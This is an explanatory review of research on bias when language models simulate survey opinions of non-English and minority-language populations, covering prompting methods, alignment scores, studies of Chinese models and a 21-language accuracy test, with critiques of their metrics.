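# Language-model bias in simulating the opinions of non-English and minority-language populations

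## How simulated opinion works and how it is scored

Simulated opinion means survey answers that a language model produces when it is told or expected to answer as a given population would. Researchers call a set of these answers a silicon sample or a synthetic sample. The target population is the real group whose opinions the model should reproduce, such as adults in Turkey or Welsh speakers in Britain. Simulated opinion appeals mostly because it costs less and is faster than surveying people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) names Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics among the companies that already sell synthetic respondents to supplement or replace human ones.

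In this field, bias means error in a consistent direction. Language models learn largely from English text, so simulations of people who speak another language may lean toward the opinions of English speakers. Simulations of a linguistic minority may also lean toward the opinions of the surrounding majority.

The practice dates from 2022, when Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Out of One, Many*, wrote short first-person life descriptions of thousands of real participants in American surveys and gave them to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The model's answers showed many of the same patterns as the participants' own. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 American poll questions to nine models without naming a group to simulate. Most of the models differed from the US public about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate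 change. Both studies used American data in English. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, attribute the early focus on US elections partly to the ready availability of good benchmark surveys.

### From training text to a survey answer

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Argyle and colleagues give the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is more likely than "bananas". Replacing "come" with "eat" reverses the order. The model acquires these probabilities in pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a process in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections when it makes mistakes. The result is called a base model. Opinions enter the model only as patterns in what kinds of people write after what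 kinds of openings, and it produces a survey answer the same way it continues any other text.

Much of the text is English, but estimates of the share depend on what is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, against about 6 percent each for Spanish and German. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, counts pages instead of sites and puts English at 20 percent and Chinese at 19. Among the million most visited sites, Chinese falls below 3 percent while English stays near 22. These figures describe the web rather than any model's training data, and developers seldom publish the share of English in that data. But Common Crawl, whose web archive supplies many training sets, describes English as overrepresented and in December 2024 began asking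 speakers of other languages to help correct this. Models perform worse in languages with less text, and simulations of those languages' speakers tend to be less accurate too.

Post-training then turns a base model into one that follows instructions. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer, which gives a second group of people influence over the answers. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that the Anthropic model they studied was pre-trained mostly on English data and received most of its human feedback from North Americans. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback shifted toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One such model, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

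A researcher can get the finished model's default answer by entering the survey question with its lettered options and naming no country or group. A country prompt adds an instruction; Durmus and colleagues, for example, asked how someone from a named country would respond. A local-language prompt translates the question and, in its pure form, changes nothing else. The same team had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations.

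A persona prompt describes an individual. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, looked up how race, gender, age, party and four other traits were distributed in an American election survey. They drew a value for each trait at random, wrote the traits up as a first-person description and added the survey question, repeating this 5,441 times, once for every respondent in the survey. Researchers can also combine a persona with a country label, so two studies that both report "persona" results may differ in whether the persona has a country. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, cite a European study in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and observed country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

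Researchers then have to convert the model's output into percentages. Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. Many later studies instead ask the question repeatedly and count the answers, assuming that each call acts like another respondent drawn from the population.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show how badly that assumption can fail. They asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they gave it the same persona and the same opinion question 50 times, it repeated one answer every single time for 57 percent of the pairs. Post-training makes this worse. In OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released every stage of training, the average error on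 a set of simple target distributions was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each stage to 0.44. (The measure is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.)

However, GPT-4o was more accurate when asked in a single call for the whole population's percentages. Its average error against real American poll results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when researchers counted its persona answers. Some of what looks like ignorance of a population may therefore come from how researchers extract the answer.

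### Three different errors

Studies often report that a model "fails to represent" a population, a phrase that can mean at least three things. Suppose 70 percent of Americans agree with a statement and 30 percent of people in country T do. In T, 80 percent of people speak the majority language, and 25 percent of them agree with the statement. Among the remaining 20 percent, who speak a minority language, 50 percent agree.

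If a model simulating T returns 50 percent, its answer is shifted toward opinion in an English-speaking country. If a model simulating T's minority returns 27 percent, it has averaged the minority into the national majority. A study that checked only the national figure would miss the second error, because 27 percent is close to the national figure of 30 percent.

Compression can be detected only by comparing several populations. Suppose 30 percent of people agree in T and 60 percent in a second country, U, but the model returns 42 percent for T and 48 percent for U. The real difference of 30 points has shrunk to 6. The answer for U moved away from the American figure of 70, so the model is not pulling both answers toward American opinion. If the study had included only T, the move from 30 to 42 would have looked like Americanization. To tell the two errors apart, researchers need populations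 whose opinions vary widely enough that the American figure differs from the middle of the range.

Sun and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to simulate answers to ten questions for 23 groups of Americans, then compared them with real answers. They measured error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. White respondents had the lowest average error, 0.25, and Black respondents the highest, 0.63. Averaging toward a majority would produce that gap, but group size cannot be the whole explanation, because political independents (0.58) and Democrats (0.55) had almost as much error as Black respondents.

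Models can also do the opposite of compression and create a difference between countries where the survey found none. In the data of Durmus and colleagues, about 31 percent of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, the same share as among Americans. With a country prompt for Russia, the model assigned that answer a probability of 73.9 percent.

### The benchmark and the two common scores

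Most studies check their simulations against the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and included 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. National teams draw representative samples of adults. The effective sample size is normally at least 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants and 1,500 in very large and diverse countries.

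The World Values Survey is a good survey, but it has limits that matter here. Most interviews took place face to face, but Americans answered online or by telephone and Canadians online. People may answer sensitive questions differently when an interviewer is in the room, so part of a measured gap between countries can come from the interview method. The samples include residents regardless of language, but the rules required translation only into languages spoken by at least 15 percent of a country's people, and most small languages have no benchmark at all. The data are also aging. Fieldwork for the eighth wave began in January 2024, according to EUI's *World Values Survey* page, and until researchers switch to that wave, a model will score lower for correctly reflecting a recent change in opinion.

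An alignment score compresses the comparison into one number between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Two versions dominate. Santurkar and colleagues use 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance:

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options, excluding refusals. W is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move along the scale. An answer can move at most N − 1 steps, so dividing W by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. The study's score is the average over all questions.

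Take a question with four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and these percentages:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| United States | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Model | 25 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

W equals the sum of the gaps between two rows' running totals, added from the left. After the first three options, the running totals are 10, 30 and 70 for the target population and 25, 65 and 90 for the model. The gaps are 15, 35 and 20 points, so W is 0.70. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives a score of 0.77. The American running totals are 30, 70 and 90, so their gaps from the model are 5, 5 and 0, W is 0.10 and the score is 0.97. The model was supposed to answer as the target population, but its answers were very close to American opinion.

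Durmus and colleagues use 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. One first averages the two distributions, P and Q, into a midpoint M, and then measures how far each lies from it:

distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, multiplies P's share for each option by the logarithm of the ratio of P's share to M's share, then adds up the results. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 to 1. In the example above, the model scores 0.69 against the target population and 0.94 against the United States. The other formula gives the same ranking but different numbers, so scores from studies that used different formulas are not comparable.

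The formulas also differ in how they score near and far misses. Suppose everyone in a population strongly agrees. A model that always answers "agree" and a model that always answers "strongly disagree" both get a Jensen-Shannon score of 0, because it ignores the order of the options. The Wasserstein score, which counts the steps between options, is 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second. This seems better for opinion scales. For questions whose options have no natural order, such as party or religion, counting steps makes no sense, and Jensen-Shannon is the safer choice.

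### Why scores mislead

A high score means little without a baseline such as random answering. The model in the example scores 0.77, but a respondent who picked at random, with a 25 percent chance of choosing each option, would score 0.87 against both the target population and the United States. On the Jensen-Shannon version, the random respondent scores 0.80 and the model scores 0.69.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All of the models leaned toward whichever option was labeled A. Reversing the options on the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few. When the researchers averaged over different orders to cancel this effect, the base models' answers were split almost evenly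 among the options, whatever the question. The models therefore seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread. A ranking of countries by alignment score could arise in the same way, even if training data and culture had no effect.

Other evidence limits how far this result can be taken. Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they shuffled the options. In the census test, instruction-tuned models distinguished between questions more than base models did, and above 70 billion parameters, instruction tuning tended to bring answers closer to those of the real population. The result is also more compatible with the repeated answers that Jang and colleagues found than it first appears, because a model that always picks A gives one fixed answer when the option order is fixed and an even split when the order changes. When Jang and colleagues varied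 the option order and the wording from call to call, the error of their persona simulations fell by 21 percent.

Averages also hide how opinions are spread. On a four-point scale, a population split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has a mean of 2.5, and so does one split evenly between "agree" and "disagree". If a model simulated the first population but gave the second set of answers, a study that compared only means would score the simulation as perfect.

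Suchecki and Florès found that two language models mostly failed to reproduce the disagreement among people who share an age, a country and a set of values. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents in 28 European countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for people of that profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. On a common scale, the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the humans'. Repeated runs added only 12 percent of the missing variation.

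Then there is decoding, the rule for picking words from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word and so returns one fixed answer. Sampling draws among the probable words and can return a different answer each time. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested what this choice does. He put 143 WVS questions to four small open models in English, German and Czech, and compared the answers with survey data from six countries. He also varied whether the model gave only a number or wrote out its reasons first. These are the results for one model, Mistral 7B, against American respondents, with differences between real populations for scale:

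| Comparison | Mean squared difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Number only, greedy | 0.094 | 1.80 |
| Number only, sampled | 0.041 | 0.77 |
| Reasons first, greedy | 0.188 | 1.95 |
| Reasons first, sampled | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| United States and United Kingdom (humans) | 0.009 | 0.07 |
| Germany and Iran (humans) | 0.069 | 0.44 |

The same model can be about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians, when only the instruction to give reasons and the decoding rule are changed.

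The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. When LLaMA 3 answered with only a number, sampling improved the mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but worsened the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. Across all models and settings, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.47. Libovický estimates that a stable mean squared difference requires about 100 sampled answers and a stable KL divergence several hundred, while most earlier studies used between one and ten.

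Libovický added a measure of how answers to different questions correlate. People who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home, and a faithful simulation should reproduce such links at their real strength. He computed the correlations between all pairs of questions and measured the distance between the resulting patterns. The distance between any two human populations was between 0.64 and 0.95. Mistral, in the setting that gave its best scores above, was 1.62 from the Americans because its answers were too strongly correlated. The models in this test had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those systems.

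Larger models are also sensitive to settings. Cummins reran one of the original silicon-sample studies by Argyle and colleagues in 66 configurations, all of them defensible. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. When two studies disagree about whether a local-language prompt helps, differences in configuration may be the cause, and only a comparison that holds the configuration constant can rule that out.

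## The GlobalOpinionQA test of 2023 and later tests of Chinese models

Durmus and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the approach Santurkar's team had used on American polls to cross-national surveys. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS. Pew doesn't ask every question in every country, so two countries' scores can be based on different questions.

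The team tested a single Anthropic model. Anthropic had trained it mostly on English text and North American feedback, and also on a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The model answered under three conditions: by default, with a country prompt, and with a local-language prompt in Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

The model's default answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions did not align its answers with the opinions of the language's speakers. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. Naming a country in the prompt did make the answers most similar to those of that country. These conclusions largely held when the researchers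 shuffled the answer options.

### What the averages hid

One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. By default, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it. Of the three groups, the model was closest to the Americans, but it underestimated their support for a strong economy by about 40 points, so it did not represent them well either.

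The country prompt had a different problem. When it named Russia, for example, the model disapproved of sex between unmarried adults far more than real Russians did. By default, the model had assigned a 67.3 percent probability to "depends on the situation" and 0.8 percent to "morally unacceptable". In its written explanation of its answer for Russia, the model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

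The most common view among Russians was "morally acceptable", at 42.1 percent, but the model gave that answer 0.5 percent and put 73.9 percent on "morally unacceptable". The model was wrong even if "someone from Russia" is read as asking for a typical person, so that the 73.9 percent is its confidence in a guess about the most common view.

Prompting the model to answer as someone from a particular country can also make its answer less like the answers people there give. By default, the model mostly agreed that people are better off in a free market. When prompted to answer as a Turk, it mostly disagreed, although a majority of the Turks surveyed agreed. The country prompt improved the average score but made some individual answers worse, so a researcher who needs the answer to one particular question can't rely on the average.

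Translating the questions also produced different answers. In the survey, 57 percent of Turks said the government should be able to prevent calls for violent protest. The model chose that answer when asked in English how a Turk would respond, but chose an answer favoring free speech when asked in Turkish. On another question, about whom to trust to stop an army from killing innocent people abroad, it picked Russia when asked how a Russian would respond and the United States when asked in Russian.

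Bad translation is an unlikely explanation, because native speakers gave a sample of 100 translated questions average ratings between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5. A simpler explanation is that the prompts did not tell the model to answer as Turks or Russians would. Without that instruction, the model gives its default answer in another language, unless it uses the language of the question as a cue for whose opinions to simulate.

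Newer models still lean the same way by default. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that three current systems gave more individualist advice than local World Values Survey answers would predict. Writing in the user's own language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's less collectivist.

### Chinese models on moral questions

Durmus and colleagues thought that English training text and English-language feedback were both likely causes of the bias. They could not separate the two, since both would push the model toward the same population's opinions. They found that varying the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, which is weak evidence against feedback as the main cause. Models built in China provide another test. Their developers work in a different culture, under a government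 that requires domestic models to embed socialist values, but train them on much of the same internet text. If the bias comes from American developers, it should shrink or reverse in these models.

It mostly doesn't. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and ten American ones. The first was a moral questionnaire of 36 statements, which 517 Chinese and 515 American participants had also answered. The second was a set of 19 WVS questions on whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, with a Chinese country prompt, an American one or none, 20 times per combination. (The paper calls these country prompts personas, though they list no individual traits.)

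The researchers standardized each set of ratings so that a habit of rating everything high would not affect the comparison. They then computed the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each human participant's, which for standardized ratings equals an ordinary correlation. A value of 1 means the same pattern of higher and lower ratings, and 0 means no relation.

All 20 models were closer to Americans than to Chinese participants on the moral questionnaire. The 15 models in the main comparison on the WVS questions were also closer to Americans. The other five were excluded because they refused some items every time. The table shows the size of the gap and how much each change narrowed it. The lower three rows are twice the paper's coefficients because each change, such as switching to Chinese, both raises similarity to Chinese participants and lowers similarity to Americans.

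| | WVS questions | Moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in favor of Americans | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Narrowing: Chinese instead of English prompt | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Narrowing: Chinese instead of American country prompt | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Narrowing: Chinese instead of American developer | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Haslett and colleagues describe all three effects as slight. That is fair for the developer's country, which accounts for about 5 percent of the gap, but it understates the effects of the language and the country prompt, which each removed roughly a quarter of the gap on the WVS questions. A user in China would close more of the gap by changing the prompt than by switching to a Chinese model, but neither change would close all of it.

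On the moral questionnaire, care, meaning concern about hurting others physically or emotionally, contributed most to the models' resemblance to Americans. Americans and the models rated statements about care highly, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. On the WVS questions, the models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, the opposite of what would be expected if models reflected the views of their developer's country.

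On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese response was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, probably because the Americans agreed with one another more. Part of the models' lean toward Americans on that questionnaire therefore comes from the human data, but all 20 models leaned that way by substantially more than the Chinese average did. On the WVS questions, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals, so the WVS result is clearer evidence of bias in the models.

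### DeepSeek and the Hofstede survey

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used a different survey and found an even stronger lean in DeepSeek. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They gave six models a 24-question survey by Geert Hofstede, a social psychologist who scored national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Each model completed the survey 20 times under each combination of language and country prompt. Luther and Brown measured a model's distance from a country by adding the gaps between their scores on the six dimensions, each of which runs from roughly 0 to 100. They call a total of up to 90 a strong alignment.

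Each cell below gives the distance to the United States first and to China second.

| Model | English | Chinese | English, as a Chinese person | Chinese, as a Chinese person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 / 299 | 120 / 234 | 139 / 177 | 63 / 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76 / 245 | 145 / 196 | 155 / 171 | 102 / 222 |
| GPT-4 | 192 / 128 | 185 / 228 | 165 / 161 | 168 / 230 |
| GPT-4o | 87 / 216 | 137 / 186 | 130 / 115 | 137 / 122 |
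| GPT-4.1 | 155 / 240 | 183 / 89 | 179 / 161 | 176 / 93 |
| GPT-5 | 77 / 223 | 99 / 213 | 268 / 164 | 182 / 149 |

Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in every setting. DeepSeek-V3 came closest of all when it answered in Chinese as a Chinese person, although that setting would be expected to move it furthest from the United States. Each of the four OpenAI models was closer to China in at least one setting, and a prompt in Chinese was enough to align GPT-4.1 strongly with China. GPT-4 was closer to China in English and closer to the United States in Chinese, which a simple effect of prompt language cannot explain.

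Across the six models, prompting in Chinese reduced the total distance to China by 15 percent compared with prompting in English. A country prompt for China, written in English, reduced it by 30 percent. Combining the two reduced it by 22 percent, less than the country prompt alone.

These distances deserve less weight than the similarities Haslett and colleagues reported. To put the models on Hofstede's scales, Luther and Brown added constants based on the range of the models' results, so a different set of models would have changed every distance in the table. They also reworded several questions to ask about "the average person", so the answers to those questions are guesses about other people's values rather than statements of the respondent's own.

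Both studies are also limited by comparing only two countries. An answer that is closer to American than to Chinese opinion might be closer still to Swedish or Australian opinion. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used 88 countries. They asked 12 models ten values questions, in English only, and placed the answers on a map of national cultures. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, including AceGPT, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text. The other ten, four of them Chinese, all landed in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries cluster.

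But changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore doubt that training text alone explains the clustering and suspect the ten-question English test produces some of it.

### Simulating Chinese respondents

A model with American default answers could still simulate Chinese people well when told to. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, tested this using 2,000 respondents from a large Chinese online survey. They gave the models each person's gender, age, education and income and counted how often the simulated answer matched the real one. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on most topics. Prompts in Chinese helped on some questions, but not consistently.

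On whether a rich person deserves better medical services, Qwen2.5 matched 54 percent of respondents and DeepSeek-V3 only 36 percent. Qwen2.5 scored well because it repeated one common answer, which it gave for 99.9 percent of the low-income personas and 96 percent of those without a degree. Its advantage is therefore no evidence that it had learned more about poorer Chinese people.

A newer Qwen model did badly on a question where Chinese opinion is distinctive. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked an American, a Polish and a Chinese model how important God is in life, on a scale from 1 to 10, using personas from the United States, Slovakia and China. About half of Chinese respondents choose 1. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had its largest error on the Chinese personas, equivalent to a Wasserstein alignment score of 0.56, the worst result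 for any model and country. This shows that Chinese origin does not guarantee accuracy. However, Qwen3-4B was by far the smallest of the three models, and its result on a single question is little evidence about Chinese models in general.

### Where the developer's country matters

Other studies find that models' views do vary with their developers. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgments in these descriptions differed by the developer's region as well as by language.

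Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, traced such differences to post-training. They compared base models from seven developers with their post-trained versions, using forced choices between pairs of countries. For six of the seven developers, post-training shifted the model toward the developer's own country or region. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was neutral on China, with a probability of about 46 percent in China's favor (log-odds of −0.15), and post-training raised that to about 95 percent (+2.91).

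Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, also conclude that models reflect the country where they were made, but their evidence is weaker. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site. For the main comparison they kept only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, so the groups were certain to differ, though not in any particular direction. When they used all the statements, Qwen matched Chinese culture but DeepSeek was often close to the American models.

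Much of the conflict disappears when the questions are separated by subject. The strongest evidence for the developer's influence concerns countries and political figures, while Chinese models lean American on questions about divorce, sex and harm to others. A Chinese company has more reason to control what its model says about China than what it says about casual sex. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It found that DeepSeek differed from Western models mainly on scenarios about institutions, such as corruption, and mainly in Mandarin, with a difference about a tenth as large in English. The paper attributes this to content moderation, on top of a general pull toward Western moral norms in all the models' Mandarin answers.

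Chinese models are an imperfect test of what causes the general pull toward American answers. Haslett and colleagues point to the amount of English online, but also to two ways American post-training could influence a Chinese model. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, which would pass on their values along with their skills. Developers also widely train models to be "harmless", a standard close to the care statements that Americans rated highly and Chinese participants did not. American answers from a Chinese model are therefore good evidence that the developer's nationality isn't the main cause, but they don't show whether the cause is English text or training methods that began in the United States.

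## Online text and accuracy in 21 languages

Comparing languages with different amounts of online text is another way to test whether a shortage of text makes simulations less accurate. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of this kind.

The team, based at Columbia University, chose 21 country-language pairs from the seventh wave of the WVS, such as Kenya and Swahili or Nigeria and Hausa. At least 175 people had answered the survey in each language. Where possible, the researchers picked languages whose speakers live mostly in one country, because text in a language like Spanish reflects the values of many countries. They then selected 94 questions and had native speakers compare each local questionnaire with the English one.

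The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo every question in the local language and told them to answer as a citizen of the country would. They averaged the answers from three runs and compared the result with the mean answer of the people who took the survey in that language. The error rate for a pair is the percentage of its 94 questions on which the model's average differed from the survey mean by at least half of that mean.

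To measure the amount of text, the team used each language's share of the world's websites, as estimated by W3Techs. Here are 12 of the 21 languages:

| Language | Share of websites (percent) | Native speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.7 | 380 |
| German | 5.4 | 95 |
| Russian | 4.1 | 150 |
| Indonesian | 1.2 | 43 |
| Greek | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Serbian | 0.2 | 12 |
| Hindi | 0.04 | 350 |
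| Burmese | 0.0025 | 33 |
| Swahili | 0.0015 | 5.3 |
| Amharic | 0.0006 | 35 |
| Hausa | 0.0001 | 54 |
| Shona | 0.0001 | 6.5 |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how many websites use it. Hindi has 26 times as many native speakers as Greek but less than a tenth as many sites. Because languages' shares of websites differ so widely, Kazemi and colleagues used the logarithm of each share, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 percent counts the same as a rise from 1 to 10 percent.

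The amount of online text in a language accounted for 72 percent of the variance in error rates between languages for GPT-4-turbo (a correlation of about −0.85) and 44 percent for GPT-4o (about −0.66). GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher in the languages with the least text than in those with the most. The countries with the most errors included Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan.

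Accuracy was higher for Swahili and Hindi than their shares of websites predicted. The researchers suggest this is because English is widely used in Kenya and India. If so, a model can learn about a population from text in a second language, and the share of websites in the first language understates how much relevant text is available.

The drop from 72 to 44 percent partly reflects progress in languages with little text, which improved by about 10 percentage points relative to languages with a lot of text. But some of the greater equality came from the newer model making more errors in languages with a lot of text, most clearly in English for the United States.

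### A rule that depends on which end of the scale is 1

The error rule has a serious flaw. It divides the model's miss by the survey mean, so the same miss counts for more when the mean is low. But the people who wrote the questionnaire chose arbitrarily which end of a scale gets the low numbers. The table shows two answers on a scale from 1 to 10, each followed by the same answer with the scale reversed.

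| | Survey mean | Model's answer | Gap in points | Gap divided by survey mean | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Same gap, scale reversed | 9 | 8 | 1 | 11% | No |
| Large gap | 8 | 5 | 3 | 38% | No |
| Same gap, scale reversed | 3 | 6 | 3 | 100% | Yes |

A one-point gap can count as an error while a three-point gap does not. If the survey mean is above 6.7, no answer on the scale is high enough to count as an error.

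Low means are probably more common in some countries than in others, so this would not be only noise. Fourteen of the 94 questions ask whether something, such as divorce, abortion or a man beating his wife, can be justified, with 1 meaning never and 10 meaning always. In a country where almost everyone says divorce is never justifiable, the mean might be 1.4, and an answer of 2.1 from the model would count as an error. In a country with a mean of 7, the model would have to answer 3.5 or less to make an error. Strict answers about divorce, abortion and sex before marriage are more common in many of the poorer and more religious countries where people speak the languages with the least text. Error rates could therefore be higher there even if the model missed by the same number of points everywhere.

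The pattern by topic fits this suspicion. Low-resource languages had more errors mainly on questions about ethical values, security and political culture. Some security questions ask how much people worry about war and terrorism, with 1 meaning "very much", so the most worried populations again get the strictest test. But a model could also know less about these subjects in poorer countries. Rescoring the answers by their distance in points, divided by the length of the scale, would show how much of the correlation the rule creates.

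Kazemi and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold arbitrary and tried others. The link with website share strengthened up to a threshold of about 60 percent and then weakened. At 10 percent, nearly every language had a high error rate, so large errors separate the languages better than small ones do. The result doesn't depend on a threshold of exactly 50 percent, but every threshold they tried has the same problem with direction.

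An earlier version of the analysis provides some indirect evidence that the link is not just a product of the rule. In that version, the team converted all scales to run from 1 to 10 and counted a gap of three points as an error, a rule that gives the same result when a scale is reversed. They dropped this approach because the type of scale affected the error rate. But they report that Mandarin had more errors in that version than its number of websites would predict, which implies that the other languages followed some trend.

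### What else differs between the languages

Apart from Hindi, the 21 languages form two clusters. Thirteen have at least 0.2 percent of websites, and seven have 0.0025 percent or less. The correlation therefore largely compares two groups of countries, and any other difference between the groups could produce it. The seven languages with the least text represent Myanmar, Kenya, the Philippines, Tajikistan, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. These countries are also poorer than most of the others, and fewer of their people are online. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for income per person or for cultural similarity to rich countries.

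With only 21 languages, the estimates are also imprecise. By the usual formula, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 72 percent for GPT-4o's 44 percent, and from about 43 to 88 percent for GPT-4-turbo's 72 percent. The link is still unlikely to be pure chance. The final dataset also leaves out Mandarin, the language that fitted the trend badly. This was legitimate because the Chinese survey lacked 18 of the questions, but dropping an outlier tends to strengthen a correlation.

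The native speakers found faults in several questionnaires. The English version says children suffer when a mother works for pay, but the Vietnamese one says they suffer when she spends too much time working. The Hausa questionnaire uses a word for terrorism where the English one refers to crime, and some of the Shona wording was unfamiliar to the translator. Such faults make countries harder to compare, but they don't necessarily make the model seem less accurate, because it got the same faulty questions as the respondents. They would make the model less accurate if it recognized a question and answered the standard English version, or if odd wording confused it more than it confused native speakers. Such confusion seems more likely in languages the model handles poorly.

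A model can fail on a Hausa question because it knows little about Hausa speakers or because it doesn't understand the question well. Asking the same questions about Nigeria in English would help separate these causes, but the study reports results only for prompts in the local language.

The errors also do not all concern values. Seventeen of the 94 questions are about how often things happen, such as robberies in the neighborhood or bribery of voters. A model may get these wrong because it lacks information about local conditions, even if it predicts local beliefs fairly well.

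Finally, the available text may be unrepresentative as well as scarce. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, classed all of the four high-error countries named above except Nigeria as "not free". People there may write different things online than they tell an interviewer, and those who write online tend to be younger and better off than the population as a whole. Adding more text from the same writers would not make it more representative.

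Given this correlation, someone who uses a model like GPT-4o to simulate speakers of a language with very few websites should expect larger errors than for German or Japanese speakers. But the correlation can't show that the lack of text causes those errors, or that adding text would remove them.

### Western culture, English and language ability

*Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation* (Qu and Wang, 2024), a smaller study from the same year, suggests that culture matters more than language. Qu and Wang gave GPT-3.5 the characteristics of real WVS respondents in six countries and asked it to predict whether each person would prioritize protecting the environment or economic growth. The prompts were in Swedish for Sweden, Portuguese for Brazil, Japanese for Japan, and English for the United States, Singapore and South Africa.

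The researchers scored the answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.239 for the United States, 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa. Agreement was modest even for the United States, and barely better than chance for Japan and South Africa.

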